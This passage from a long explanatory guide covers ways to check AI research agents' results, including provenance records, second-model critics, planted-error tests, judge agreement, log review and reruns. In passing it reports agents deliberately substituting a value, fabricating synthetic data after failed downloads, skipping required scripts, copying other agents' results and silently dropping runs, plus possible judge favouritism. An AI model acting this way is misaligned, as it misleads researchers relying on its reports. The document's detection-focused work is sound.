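Training takes the most resources. It used about 36,000 examples and roughly 480 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. The trained agent averaged about 25 seconds on short data questions and nearly nine minutes on research reports. Instructing an ordinary agent to structure its evidence also improved grounding, but less than training did.

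### Inserting values instead of retyping them

A research team can use placeholders without training its own agent. The agent's analysis script saves each result under a descriptive name, and the agent writes the slide text with placeholders:

> Method B reached {method_B.mean_test_accuracy}% ({method_B.finished_runs} runs).

A second script fills in the values from the result file. If the team later repeats the two crashed runs and recalculates the mean, they can update the slide by running the script again. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this practice to remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they didn't test it.

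A placeholder can point to the wrong entry. A name such as "method_B.mean_test_accuracy" makes this error less likely than "result_2" does, and easier to spot in the template. An agent can also deliberately substitute a value, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the quantum simulation task, and a script can then insert that value.

It also matters whether the model or software chooses the numbers in the text. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of writing reports from finished statistical results. In free writing, the model chose and typed the numbers. In a second method, the model chose them and software put them into a template. In a third, "claim-locked reporting", software fixed the numbers, the direction of each effect and the strongest permitted wording before the model wrote the connecting text.

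| Method | Same numbers in repeated brain-imaging reports | Effect reversed in clinical-trial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Template filled by the model | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0.0% |

The first column measures how much the numbers overlap between repeated reports on the same results. Claim-locked reporting scores high by design because the software chooses the same numbers each time, whether or not they are correct. The second column, which covers 120 reports per method, excluding those without a clear direction, is more informative. It shows that a template alone didn't stop the model from describing an increase as a decrease or the reverse.

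In one example, a comparison of brain scans from people with and without obesity first found 10,041 connections that differed between the groups, but only eight remained after adjusting for body mass index. A template could insert 10,041 correctly and leave out the adjustment. In claim-locked reporting, the two numbers formed a single claim, and the software forbade phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

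For the invented project, a locked claim could contain both means, the numbers of runs and the interval for the difference, with "no clear difference" as the strongest permitted wording. Fan and colleagues didn't test this case, because they left out clinical trials without a significant effect.

Claim-locked reports also took less time and fewer tokens to write. With one model, a brain-imaging report took a median of 77 seconds and about 4,200 output tokens, compared with 112 seconds and 5,400 tokens for free writing. These figures don't include the work of defining claim types and wording rules for a new field, which may not be worthwhile for a three-slide deck. Using placeholders alone takes much less preparation.

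### A provenance record for one slide number

People lose track of sources too. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) checked 26 values that researchers at a materials laboratory had typed into its notebook. Thirteen agreed with the attached instrument files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart that the laboratory's software could extract. The notebook didn't record which file or software version had produced a value, so no one could tell from it why the four values differed.

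They redesigned the notebook to store each value with its source file, the software and its version, and the name of the extracted quantity. For a calculated value, it stores the formula and its inputs. It also stores choices made during the analysis, such as which parts of a surface the analyst compared to measure a coating's thickness. For one coating, that choice could give a thickness anywhere from 230 to 770 nanometres. The equivalent choice in the invented project is which runs to include in the mean.

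The notebook can repeat each extraction later and flag any value that has changed. Language-model agents recorded 46 values in two studies, and all 46 passed this check. This mainly confirms that the system works as designed, because the check applied the same software to the same files. A separate script provided stronger evidence by recalculating the values from the raw files. It matched 44 values closely and the other two to within about 10 per cent.

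Other recent designs store similar information. *NumTrace* (2026), which checks reports written by financial analysis agents, records each number's exact location in the source, stated unit and period. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes linking results to the code version, data, seed and software environment, but does not implement this. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a log that keeps earlier versions of a claim when an agent revises it.

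A record for the 71.8 per cent on the slide could be as short as this, with invented names and identifiers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Method B, mean test accuracy, 71.8% |
| Runs included | b-101, b-102, b-103 (seeds 1 to 3) |
| Runs excluded | b-104, b-105 (seeds 4 and 5), crashed because of a hardware fault |
| Metric | test/accuracy, last logged value |
| Query | method_b_query.json, run on 5 October 2026 |
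| Data returned | method_b_runs.csv, with its hash |
| Calculation | compare_methods.py, code version 4f2c9e1 |
| Saved result | summary.json, entry method_B.mean_test_accuracy |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file will almost certainly have a different hash. The team should keep the returned data as well as the query, because someone may later edit or delete runs in the tracker. The code version identifies the exact script, even if the agent has since changed the file.

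The slide needs only a short source line, such as "Mean of runs b-101 to b-103". The full record can go in the speaker notes or in a file beside the deck. Software should fill in as many of the record's fields as possible, because an agent typing from memory can get a run identifier wrong, just as it can an accuracy figure.

The record also needs protection from the agent. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a harness for financial agents that doesn't accept a file as evidence if the model wrote or edited it, even when the contents match a genuine result. The harness also checks each number against the run the agent cites, so the same value from another run can't support it. In the invented project, method A's 71.8 with seed 2 would not count as evidence for method B's mean.

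### What tracing cannot show

A traceable number can come from a flawed experiment. In the earlier example of data leakage, a provenance record for method B's inflated 74.3 per cent could be correct in every field. A result chosen as the best of 20 runs can also be traced, but a record of that run alone wouldn't show the other 19.

The same applies to choices in the analysis. A colleague can see from the record for 71.8 per cent that the team excluded two runs and why, and can then question the decision. The record can't establish that a hardware fault caused the crashes or that three runs are enough for a comparison.

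Software can't trace some claims to a source. The checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues skips plain whole numbers, such as a count of seeds, and can't detect a result that the agent left out. It also can't judge whether a word such as "improves" is justified, and that word was the unsupported part of the original slide.

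## Review by a second model

A language model can flag a word such as "improves" as unjustified, which tracing software can't do. But it might also miss a problem or flag a correct statement, so its value depends on how often it makes each mistake.

### Critics and judges

A post-hoc critic reads a finished analysis and lists its problems. A live critic follows the work in progress and can interrupt it. A judge scores the result against written criteria.

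Goodfire gave its 2025 agents a post-hoc critic, which reviewed an experiment's output for errors, flawed methods and other limitations. It also used a live critic, which watched for shortcuts such as generating synthetic data when a download fails. The live critic intervened through hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. Researchers could also discuss a session separately with a second model. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcript of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and found an error in the experiment's code. Goodfire doesn't say how often its critics missed errors or raised false alarms.

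The judge in *Into the Unknown* received each paper with its code and logs, and answered a list of specific questions about them. Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions from the scientists' requirements, and the scientists made 112 edits to the task documents. The 135 submissions took about 1,943 hours to produce and 63 hours to evaluate. Written criteria make verdicts easier to compare, but the judge may ignore a fault that no criterion covers.

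Any reviewer is limited by the material it receives. The table below uses the invented project, and each row adds to the material in the rows above it.

| Material | A fault the reviewer could now find |
|---|---|
| Slides | The deck claims an improvement without giving the number of runs |
| Result files | The slide gives 72.4% as method B's mean, but that is the result for seed 1 |
| Analysis code | The script drops every run with the status "crashed" |
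| Agent's log | The agent also calculated the mean of all five runs and didn't report it |
| Access to the tracker | The agent's query missed a repeat of seed 4 |

A more capable model can't make up for missing material, which fits the earlier finding by Luo and colleagues that an LLM judge did little better than chance until it had the logs and code.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting known errors in papers and counting how many it reports. In an early test by Liu and Shah, language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

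In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They planted 357 errors in numbers, mathematics, citations and general matters such as the description of methods. One subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body, while a blatant one made two shares of a whole add up to 115 per cent.

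Each reviewer read three altered copies and one unaltered copy of every paper. Three models from different vendors then decided whether each review reported the planted errors. The table shows the detection rates on the machine-learning papers. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the detailed prompt had 978 lines of instructions.

| Reviewer | All errors, short prompt | All errors, detailed prompt | Numerical errors, detailed prompt |
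|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 34% | 73% | 87% |

A shorter version of the detailed prompt still brought GPT-5.5 to 76 per cent, so a useful request doesn't need hundreds of lines.

With the short prompt, Claude Code found fewer errors than a single call to the same model without tools, apparently because it didn't use its ability to run calculations. In the astrophysics runs with that prompt, it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 scripts, and its detection of numerical errors rose from 42 to 91 per cent. A researcher who wants a reviewer to recalculate the numbers should therefore ask for that explicitly.

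The false-alarm rates come from the unaltered copies. With the detailed prompt, nine of GPT-5.5's 69 objections to the machine-learning papers (13 per cent) were clearly false. The three models that reviewed these papers with that prompt had rates from 11.5 to 22.7 per cent. On astrophysics papers, the rate was below 9 per cent for every system except two small open-weight reviewers. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30 per cent were false on astrophysics papers and 67 per cent on machine-learning papers, compared with 3 per cent of general objections.

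These rates exclude objections that the adjudicators found ambiguous. They are also shares of the objections raised, so they don't measure how likely a reviewer is to object to a correct number.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. The adjudicating models' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they knew which error to look for, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was valid.

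For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the weakest, a commercial tool, caught 30. Litvak only spot-checked the errors and the scoring. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in total, but Litvak didn't check the ones that didn't match a planted error, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked whether any were unreported. An agent that leaves the two crashed runs off a slide makes the same kind of omission. A reviewer can check for such omissions if it has a list of what the report must contain.

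Most of the numerical errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues contradicted something else in the paper. The 91 per cent detection rate therefore doesn't apply to misattributed numbers that are consistent with the rest of the paper, because a reviewer needs the result files to find them.

### Whether a different model finds more

In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together caught 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best model alone. Adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

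Pooling also means more comments to check. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including any duplicates. Someone who pooled them all would not know how many were right.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and Claude, which reviewed the work in a fresh session without the conversation that had produced it.

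| Two reviews of the same work | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by Claude, in separate sessions | 42.7% |
| One by Claude, one by a different model | 56.7% |

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a stronger reviewer from the effect of using a different one.

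The reviewers found partly different errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 41 per cent of the errors that either found. Two sessions with the same model overlapped more, at 52 per cent. The difference between those sessions conflicts with Litvak's finding that repeated runs added nothing. The two studies used different models, errors and kinds of document, so a researcher can't assume that repeating a review is useless.

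A different model isn't automatically a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model in Song's test, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

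Having the same model review the work in a fresh session made little difference. The F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, was 28.6 per cent in a fresh session and 27.1 per cent in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Song's records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, and Song excluded one set of these reviews because their origin was uncertain. Song's and Litvak's results together support adding a capable second model, but neither study gives a dependable estimate of the gain.

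### Checking numbers against result files

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a narrower task than reviewing a whole paper. It received one reported number at a time, with the surrounding text, the annotators' labelling guide and the three best-matching entries from the result files. It had to choose one of the annotators' four labels and could not open other files.

The model recognised 97 per cent of the traceable numbers among those held back from tuning. Its main weakness was misattribution; across all the labelled results, it accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source. The researchers' word-matching checker accepted only 7 of the 53 numbers without proper support, but it also accepted far fewer of the correct ones than the model did.

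The two methods work better together. The published totals for the 129 held-back results make it possible to work out all four combinations of verdicts:

| Checker | Claude Opus 5.5 | Results | Traceable, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Traceable | 52 | 51 |
| Not certified | Traceable | 50 | 40 |
| Certified | Not traceable | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Not traceable | 22 | 3 |

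Numbers that both Claude and the checker accepted were almost always traceable, but one in five of those that only Claude accepted was untraceable. All five numbers that only the checker accepted were untraceable, so a number that Claude rejects is worth investigating even if the checker has certified it, although five cases is a small sample.

These results suggest running the checker first, because it costs nothing to rerun, and then having the language model read every number. A person can start with the numbers the model rejected, confirm those that only the model accepted, and accept those that passed both checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly recommend using the model to sort uncertified numbers for human review, not to give final verdicts.

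The labelled sample contained a high share of certified numbers, so an ordinary report would leave a larger share for a person to check. The model also depended on the checker to find the three candidate entries, and it may reject a correct number if the correct entry isn't among them.

### When two judges disagree

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested how much a benchmark's integrity verdicts depend on the judge. They had Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, regrade 30 submissions from Into the Unknown that GPT-6 Astra had graded in Codex. Both judges used the same instructions, criteria and scoring code.

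| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement of GPT-6 Astra with itself on repeated grading | 93–99% of criteria |
| Agreement of Claude Opus 5.5 with itself | 98–100% of criteria |
| Agreement between the two judges | 82% of criteria |
| Submissions that passed the integrity gate with GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 30 |
| Submissions that passed the integrity gate with Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 30 |

Claude passed seven submissions that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. The self-agreement figures come from just the four submissions that Claude graded more than once.

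A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One judge might always accept "400 epochs" in a paper as a harmless approximation of the 320 in the logs, while another always calls it a false claim. Both would be consistent, but at most one could be right. The researchers didn't have people decide the 438 verdicts on which the judges differed, so the test can't show which judge was more accurate.

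The judges' 82 per cent agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because most criteria pass and two judges would often agree by chance. On the integrity criteria alone, they agreed on 81 per cent, with a reported kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Together these figures imply that the judges would agree on about 70 per cent of the integrity criteria by chance.

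Each judge model was made by a company whose agents it graded. Earlier research found that language models can recognise and prefer their own writing, so a judge might be more lenient with agents from the same company.

| Developer of the graded agents | Integrity criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
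| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude found a lower failure rate than Astra for all three groups, with the largest drop, 8.6 percentage points, for Anthropic's agents. This is consistent with favouritism, but the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. The drops are hard to compare in percentage points because Astra's failure rate for OpenAI's agents was only 3.5%. In relative terms, the rate for OpenAI's agents fell by more than the rate for Anthropic's.

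Even a clear difference between the groups would not have proved favouritism, because the judges also ran in different harnesses and had different restrictions on which files they could open. Like Astra, Claude ranked OpenAI's agents first, which makes it less likely that Astra's ranking was due only to a preference for its own company.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested for such a preference more directly, by checking whether a judge was more likely than judges from other vendors to credit a reviewer from its own vendor with finding a planted error. On average, it was slightly less likely to do so on astrophysics papers (by 1.4 points), and there was almost no difference on machine-learning papers. But these judges had a description of each planted error, which left little room for preference. The result may not apply to deciding whether a paper describes its experiments honestly, which involves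 more judgement.

A pass from one judge is therefore weak evidence that a report is sound. The judge's reasons are more useful to a researcher, because the judge has to cite evidence for each verdict and a person can look up that evidence.

### Reading the agent's log

A result can look right even if the agent didn't do the work behind it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to reproduce a figure by running a paper's scripts, but took the answer from text files and never ran the scripts. The figure alone might not reveal this, but the log would show which files the agent opened and which commands it ran.

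Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to relying on logs. Better benchmarks wouldn't make logs unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. Judging only the outcome isn't enough either, because an outcome reached by a shortcut may not predict how the agent will do on the next task. The most practical objection is that logs are so long that another language model has to read them, and that model can also be wrong. The researchers reply that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps.

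Their case study gives some idea of how reliably models review agent logs. It used 50 airline customer-service tasks that agents had often failed. Two models read logs of failed attempts, along with the airline's policy and the expected answer, to decide whether each task itself was faulty. The researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty.

| Log reader | Faulty tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (of 25) |
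|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |

The models missed few problems but raised many false alarms. The researchers started from an automated list and then checked each task by hand, so their labels may lean towards the models' answers. A separate team at Amazon disagreed with the labels on nine tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers differed from them on ten.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend turning a general question into specific conditions, then checking the second model's answers against human labels on logs that were not used to write those conditions. For the invented project, "Did the agent do anything wrong?" is too vague. A researcher could instead ask the second model to list every run that the agent retrieved but left out of the mean, with the line of code that excluded it. If the model lists b-104 and b-105, the researcher can confirm this in the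 script within a minute.

The second model needs a log complete enough to answer the question it is checking. If the harness saves only the first lines of each query result, the model can't tell whether the query returned all ten runs. The model also needs the researcher's original request, because leaving out the crashed runs is an undisclosed choice unless the researcher asked for that.

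## Rerunning the analysis

A rerun repeats part of an agent's finished work and compares the results, so it can expose errors that look normal to a reviewer reading the text and the log. People use "rerun" for at least four different checks, and an error that one of them catches may be missed by the others.

### Four kinds of rerun

| Check | What stays the same | Errors it can reveal | Errors it will repeat |
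|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same code again | Data and code | A number the code doesn't produce, notebook cells run out of order, a missing file | The wrong runs, the wrong metric, a bug, an overstated conclusion |
| Ask the same agent again in a new session | Data, request and model | Occasional slips, choices the agent makes differently each time | The model's habits, a misreading that the request or data invites |
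| Have another agent or person analyse the data | Data and question | Bugs in the first script, results that depend on one analyst's choices | Faults in the data, habits that both analysts share |
| Repeat the experiment | Method and usually the training code | A gain that came from lucky seeds or from picking the best run | Data leakage, bugs in the training code |

In the invented project, the script that averages method B's three finished runs will return 71.8 every time. A second request to the agent might return 69.1 if the agent includes the crashed runs this time. A colleague who starts from the ten rows might compare only seeds 1 to 3 and find that B leads by 0.5 points. New training runs would show whether B's lead holds with other seeds. If test images had leaked into the training folder, all four checks could still reproduce the inflated accuracy.

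### What identical code can confirm

Running the same code again can reveal possible errors in published research. In the 2026 study *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro had a language model rerun 4,452 replication packages, the code and data that economists publish with their articles. The workflow automatically flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, but these are not confirmed errors.

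Reproducing an analysis's numbers exactly does not test its reasoning. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five projects by autonomous research agents. A reviewer reran the analyses in all five first drafts and reproduced their numbers, but asked for major revisions to four. The main objections were to how the drafts interpreted their results. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results.

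Published results can also depend heavily on the choice of analysis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) reproduced the original estimates of ten empirical papers from a management journal. One agent then proposed other defensible ways to analyse each dataset, another rejected the invalid ones, and a third ran the rest. For seven of the ten papers, at most 30 per cent of these analyses gave a statistically significant result in the published direction, though the direction alone usually held. These percentages depend on the agents' judgement of which analyses and significance tests were valid, but rerunning the original code would not have shown that the results were sensitive to the choice of analysis.

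### Measuring consistency over repeated attempts

Asking the same agent again tests its consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define consistency as similar behaviour under identical conditions and measure it in four ways:

| What they compare | Formula | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)² | All attempts at a task succeed, or all fail |
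| Types of action | 1 − average divergence | All attempts use the same mix of actions |
| Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance | All attempts take the same actions in the same order |
| Resources | exp(−average σ/μ) | All attempts use the same time, money and so on |

T is the number of tasks, and p̂ₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the mix of actions differs between two attempts. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, divided by the length of the longer sequence. For resources, σ/μ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The overall consistency score averages the scores for outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action measures sharing one third of the weight.

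An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcomes, so the measure has to accompany accuracy, not replace it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for every model, even though the researchers turned off random word selection where the model allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar types of action but vary the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases.

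Neither benchmark consists of research analyses. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) comes closer. It tested six models on writing code for one data-analysis task. Results differed between runs with identical settings, and two runs could lead to different conclusions. The models wrote their code in one attempt, so agents that run and correct their code may behave differently. However, the marketplace agent described earlier could run queries and still changed its tables or interpretation on most repeated questions.

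### When a majority vote helps

Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time. This could mean that it always solves four requests in five and always fails the fifth, in which case asking again changes nothing. Or it could have an 80 per cent chance on every request. Its outcome consistency is 1 in the first case and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 in the second. (With only five attempts per task, the measured score would average about 0.49, because small samples exaggerate how one-sided the results are.)

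In the second case, each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the attempts are independent, at least one of five is right 99.97 per cent of the time (pass@5 in benchmarks), but all five are right only 0.8⁵ = 33 per cent of the time (pass^5). A researcher who sends one request and uses the answer has an 80 per cent chance of using a correct one.

A majority vote can improve on that. With three independent attempts, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

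0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Five attempts raise this to 0.942. The calculation assumes a question with two possible answers, such as whether the data show that method B is better, so all wrong attempts give the same answer.

Now suppose half of the agent's errors have a shared cause. In 10 per cent of requests, a misleading column name leads every attempt to the same wrong answer. In the other 90 per cent, each attempt is independently right with probability 8/9. A single attempt is still right 80 per cent of the time, but voting helps much less:

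| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| Five identical answers are right | 99.9% | 83.3% | 80% |

When half of the errors are shared, no number of attempts can raise the majority's accuracy above 90 per cent. The last row, which matters more to someone reading the answers, shows that five identical answers are right only 83 per cent of the time, barely more often than a single answer. They would be almost conclusive if the errors were independent.

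### Many agents, one dataset

Gao and Xiao also gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, such as whether trading volume had grown. The agents worked in isolated environments because, in trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied other agents' results.

The agents' estimates for trading volume had an interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 per cent of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points. For market efficiency, the choice between signed and absolute values was enough to change the direction of the typical estimate. Both options appear in the research literature, so most of this spread came from agents defining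 the question differently, and little came from careless execution.

Two agents' errors are also partly correlated, even when the agents run in separate sessions. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each consistently favored certain measures, so if a team asks one model many times, the answers may agree because of those preferences. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of results. The spread shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. An agent's agreement with an answer it has already seen is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

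In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the quantity that agents had to estimate, which removed one source of disagreement. In 4,946 runs on three datasets, agents still reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. An AI auditor accepted 67 per cent of the runs, but even these disagreed with one another. Choices such as which variables to adjust for and how to calculate the standard error accounted for much of the variation in results.

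The wording of the request also affected the results. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect. A researcher who wants an independent check should therefore ask the agent whether method B differs from method A, rather than ask it for evidence that B is better.

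Human experts disagree in similar ways. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams disagreed even on the direction of an effect in social policy. In the study most comparable to Gao and Xiao's experiment, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about market quality. Their results varied between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

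The 150 agents covered a narrower range of methods than the human teams, perhaps partly because they all ran on two models from one company. The spread among agents is therefore better read as a lower bound on how much defensible analyses could differ. A fixed list of alternatives can also miss choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recorded in one set of agent analyses were not on the list researchers had prepared.

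### Reproducing papers from a leading conference

SAI Labs, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used AI agents to examine all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded its materials, reran experiments where possible and compared the results with the published ones.

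Two press accounts give different totals. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in 34 of these papers and over 80 per cent of the claims in eight. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports 105 completed reproductions, of which 34 confirmed more than 40 per cent of the claims and eight confirmed more than 80 per cent. Two claims out of five is 40 per cent, so both accounts probably describe the same 34 papers. The eight papers with over 80 per cent of claims reproduced make up 9 per cent of the first total and 8 per cent of the second.

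These figures don't mean that more than nine in ten of the papers are wrong. Only 104 of the 168 had open code, according to Huxiu. Many attempts failed because the code didn't run, files were missing or the instructions were incomplete, and some papers depended on public models that had since gone offline. In other cases the agents got results that didn't match the paper's.

Such rates depend heavily on which papers are selected and what is counted. *ReproBridge* (2026) sampled 36 ICML papers with accessible code and affordable computing needs, and examined 1,463 results from their main tables. About 70 per cent of the reference results were numerically compatible with the published ones. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a Hugging Face event in which participants used coding agents on 2,226 papers. Automated judges found at least one verified claim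 in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent.

### Why a reproduction fails

A mismatch may mean that the paper is wrong. Its authors may have reported their best run or changed the code after producing a table. But in the Hugging Face event, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and the paper alone can't explain why teams that worked from it disagreed.

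Agents often fail to reproduce research by themselves. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning papers after its researchers had verified the required materials, and every agent still failed on most of the papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent completed 14 per cent of the tasks in full, although it earned 59 per cent of the available partial credit. Agents often built a plausible model and ran it, but were weakest at validating the result.

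Missing information is the third possible cause, and Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, tried to separate it from agent error. They had agents retrace 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* in two rounds on different models, and a human expert reviewed the findings. Eleven of the papers had at least one ambiguity that forced the agent to make a choice the paper didn't settle. One gave the size of the same set of simulations as 330 in the text, 1,000 in one part of a figure and 200 in another.

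Such choices can substantially change a result. An earlier paper reported that old stars near the centre of the Milky Way spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is roughly 3,260 light-years). The agents couldn't recover this value reliably, so the researchers listed three ways to select the stars, two ways to treat the crowded plane of the galaxy and two ways to correct the distance measurements. All 12 combinations ran without failing and gave values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, one of them close to 2.7.

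The paper stated the distance correction, but the agents did not recognise that it affected this calculation until they saw the 12 results. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection at once. The case therefore involves both a gap in the paper and a failure by the agents, which a single "not reproduced" verdict would not show.

The figure of 11 of 13 counts ambiguities, not wrong papers. Some of these ambiguities may come from garbled text or supplementary files that the agents couldn't open. The preprint still has blanks where the model names and number of runs should be, so the study itself is hard to repeat.

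Comparing intermediate results helps locate the cause of a discrepancy. In the Milky Way study, the agents selected nearly 30,000 stars, compared with 18,000 to 20,000 in the paper, so the analyses had diverged before anyone calculated a distance. In the invented project, a colleague who gets 69.1 instead of 71.8 should first compare the number of rows behind each mean. If one mean used five rows and the other used three, that would explain the difference without further experiments.

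### When a rerun is worth its cost

A rough rule is that a rerun is worth its cost when

chance that the result is wrong × chance that the rerun reveals it × cost of acting on the wrong result > cost of the rerun

Suppose the team will spend $20,000 on a larger training run if it concludes that method B is better. If that conclusion has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and new seeds have a 50 per cent chance of revealing the error, it is reasonable to spend up to $2,000 on new seeds (0.2 × 0.5 × $20,000). A rerun can't reveal an error that it would repeat, such as leakage, so no spending on new seeds is justified to check for one.

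| Check | When to use it | What the team must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Same code | For every reported analysis, since it usually takes minutes | The data the query returned, the script and the software versions |
| Same agent | When the request left choices open | The exact request, the model version, the harness settings and the data |
| Independent analysis | Before a decision that depends on the result | All rows before exclusions, the meaning of each field and the question |
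| New experiment | When the gap is close to the noise and the decision is expensive | The training code, settings, seeds, dataset version and any starting weights |

The provenance record described earlier covers most of the first row, and anything missing makes the later rows harder. In RECLAIM, the strongest agent reproduced 41 per cent of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27 per cent without the weights and 12 per cent without the code.

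Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558 for 450 agent sessions, or about $3.50 each, while the earlier human study took about 27 person-years. Repeating published experiments costs much more, with a median of about $8,900 per paper in the SAI test and more than $100,000 for 17 papers, according to Huxiu's article.

For the three slides, the team could rerun the script and ask two different models to analyse the ten rows without seeing the first answer. If their answers differ, the team should look for the analysis choice that caused the difference instead of taking a vote. Repeating seeds 4 and 5 of method B would then provide data that reanalysis cannot.

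## What a researcher should check by hand

Agents can produce results faster than people can review them. A researcher needs time to compare a result with the runs and decide whether to believe it, and a team can't buy more of that time as easily as it can buy computing time for a rerun.

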